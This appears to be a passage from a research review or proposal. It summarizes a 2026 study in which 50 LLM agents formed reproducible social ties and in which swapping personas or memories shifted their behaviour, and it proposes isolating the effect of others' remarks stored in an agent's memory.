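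*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this design. The researchers ran a society of 50 agents, with written personas and self-written memories, ten times from the same starting point. The agents had no assigned goals and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. Some of the same pairs formed lasting connections in several runs, more often than chance would predict, which suggests that part of the social structure came from the agents. However, the result did not pass the strictest test with other models or sets of personas.

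They also saved copies of the agents and exchanged either their personas or their memories. Across 20 pairs, each kind of exchange moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and memories had a slightly larger effect than personas. When an agent restarted in a running society with another agent's persona and memories, it behaved like the other agent from its next turn.

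This is good evidence that what an agent writes down while interacting with others affects what it does later. But Alisch and colleagues swapped whole memories, which may contain the agent's plans, its opinions of others and its usual way of writing, as well as what others have said about it. To isolate the effect of others' views of an agent, they could change only the remarks about it in its memory.
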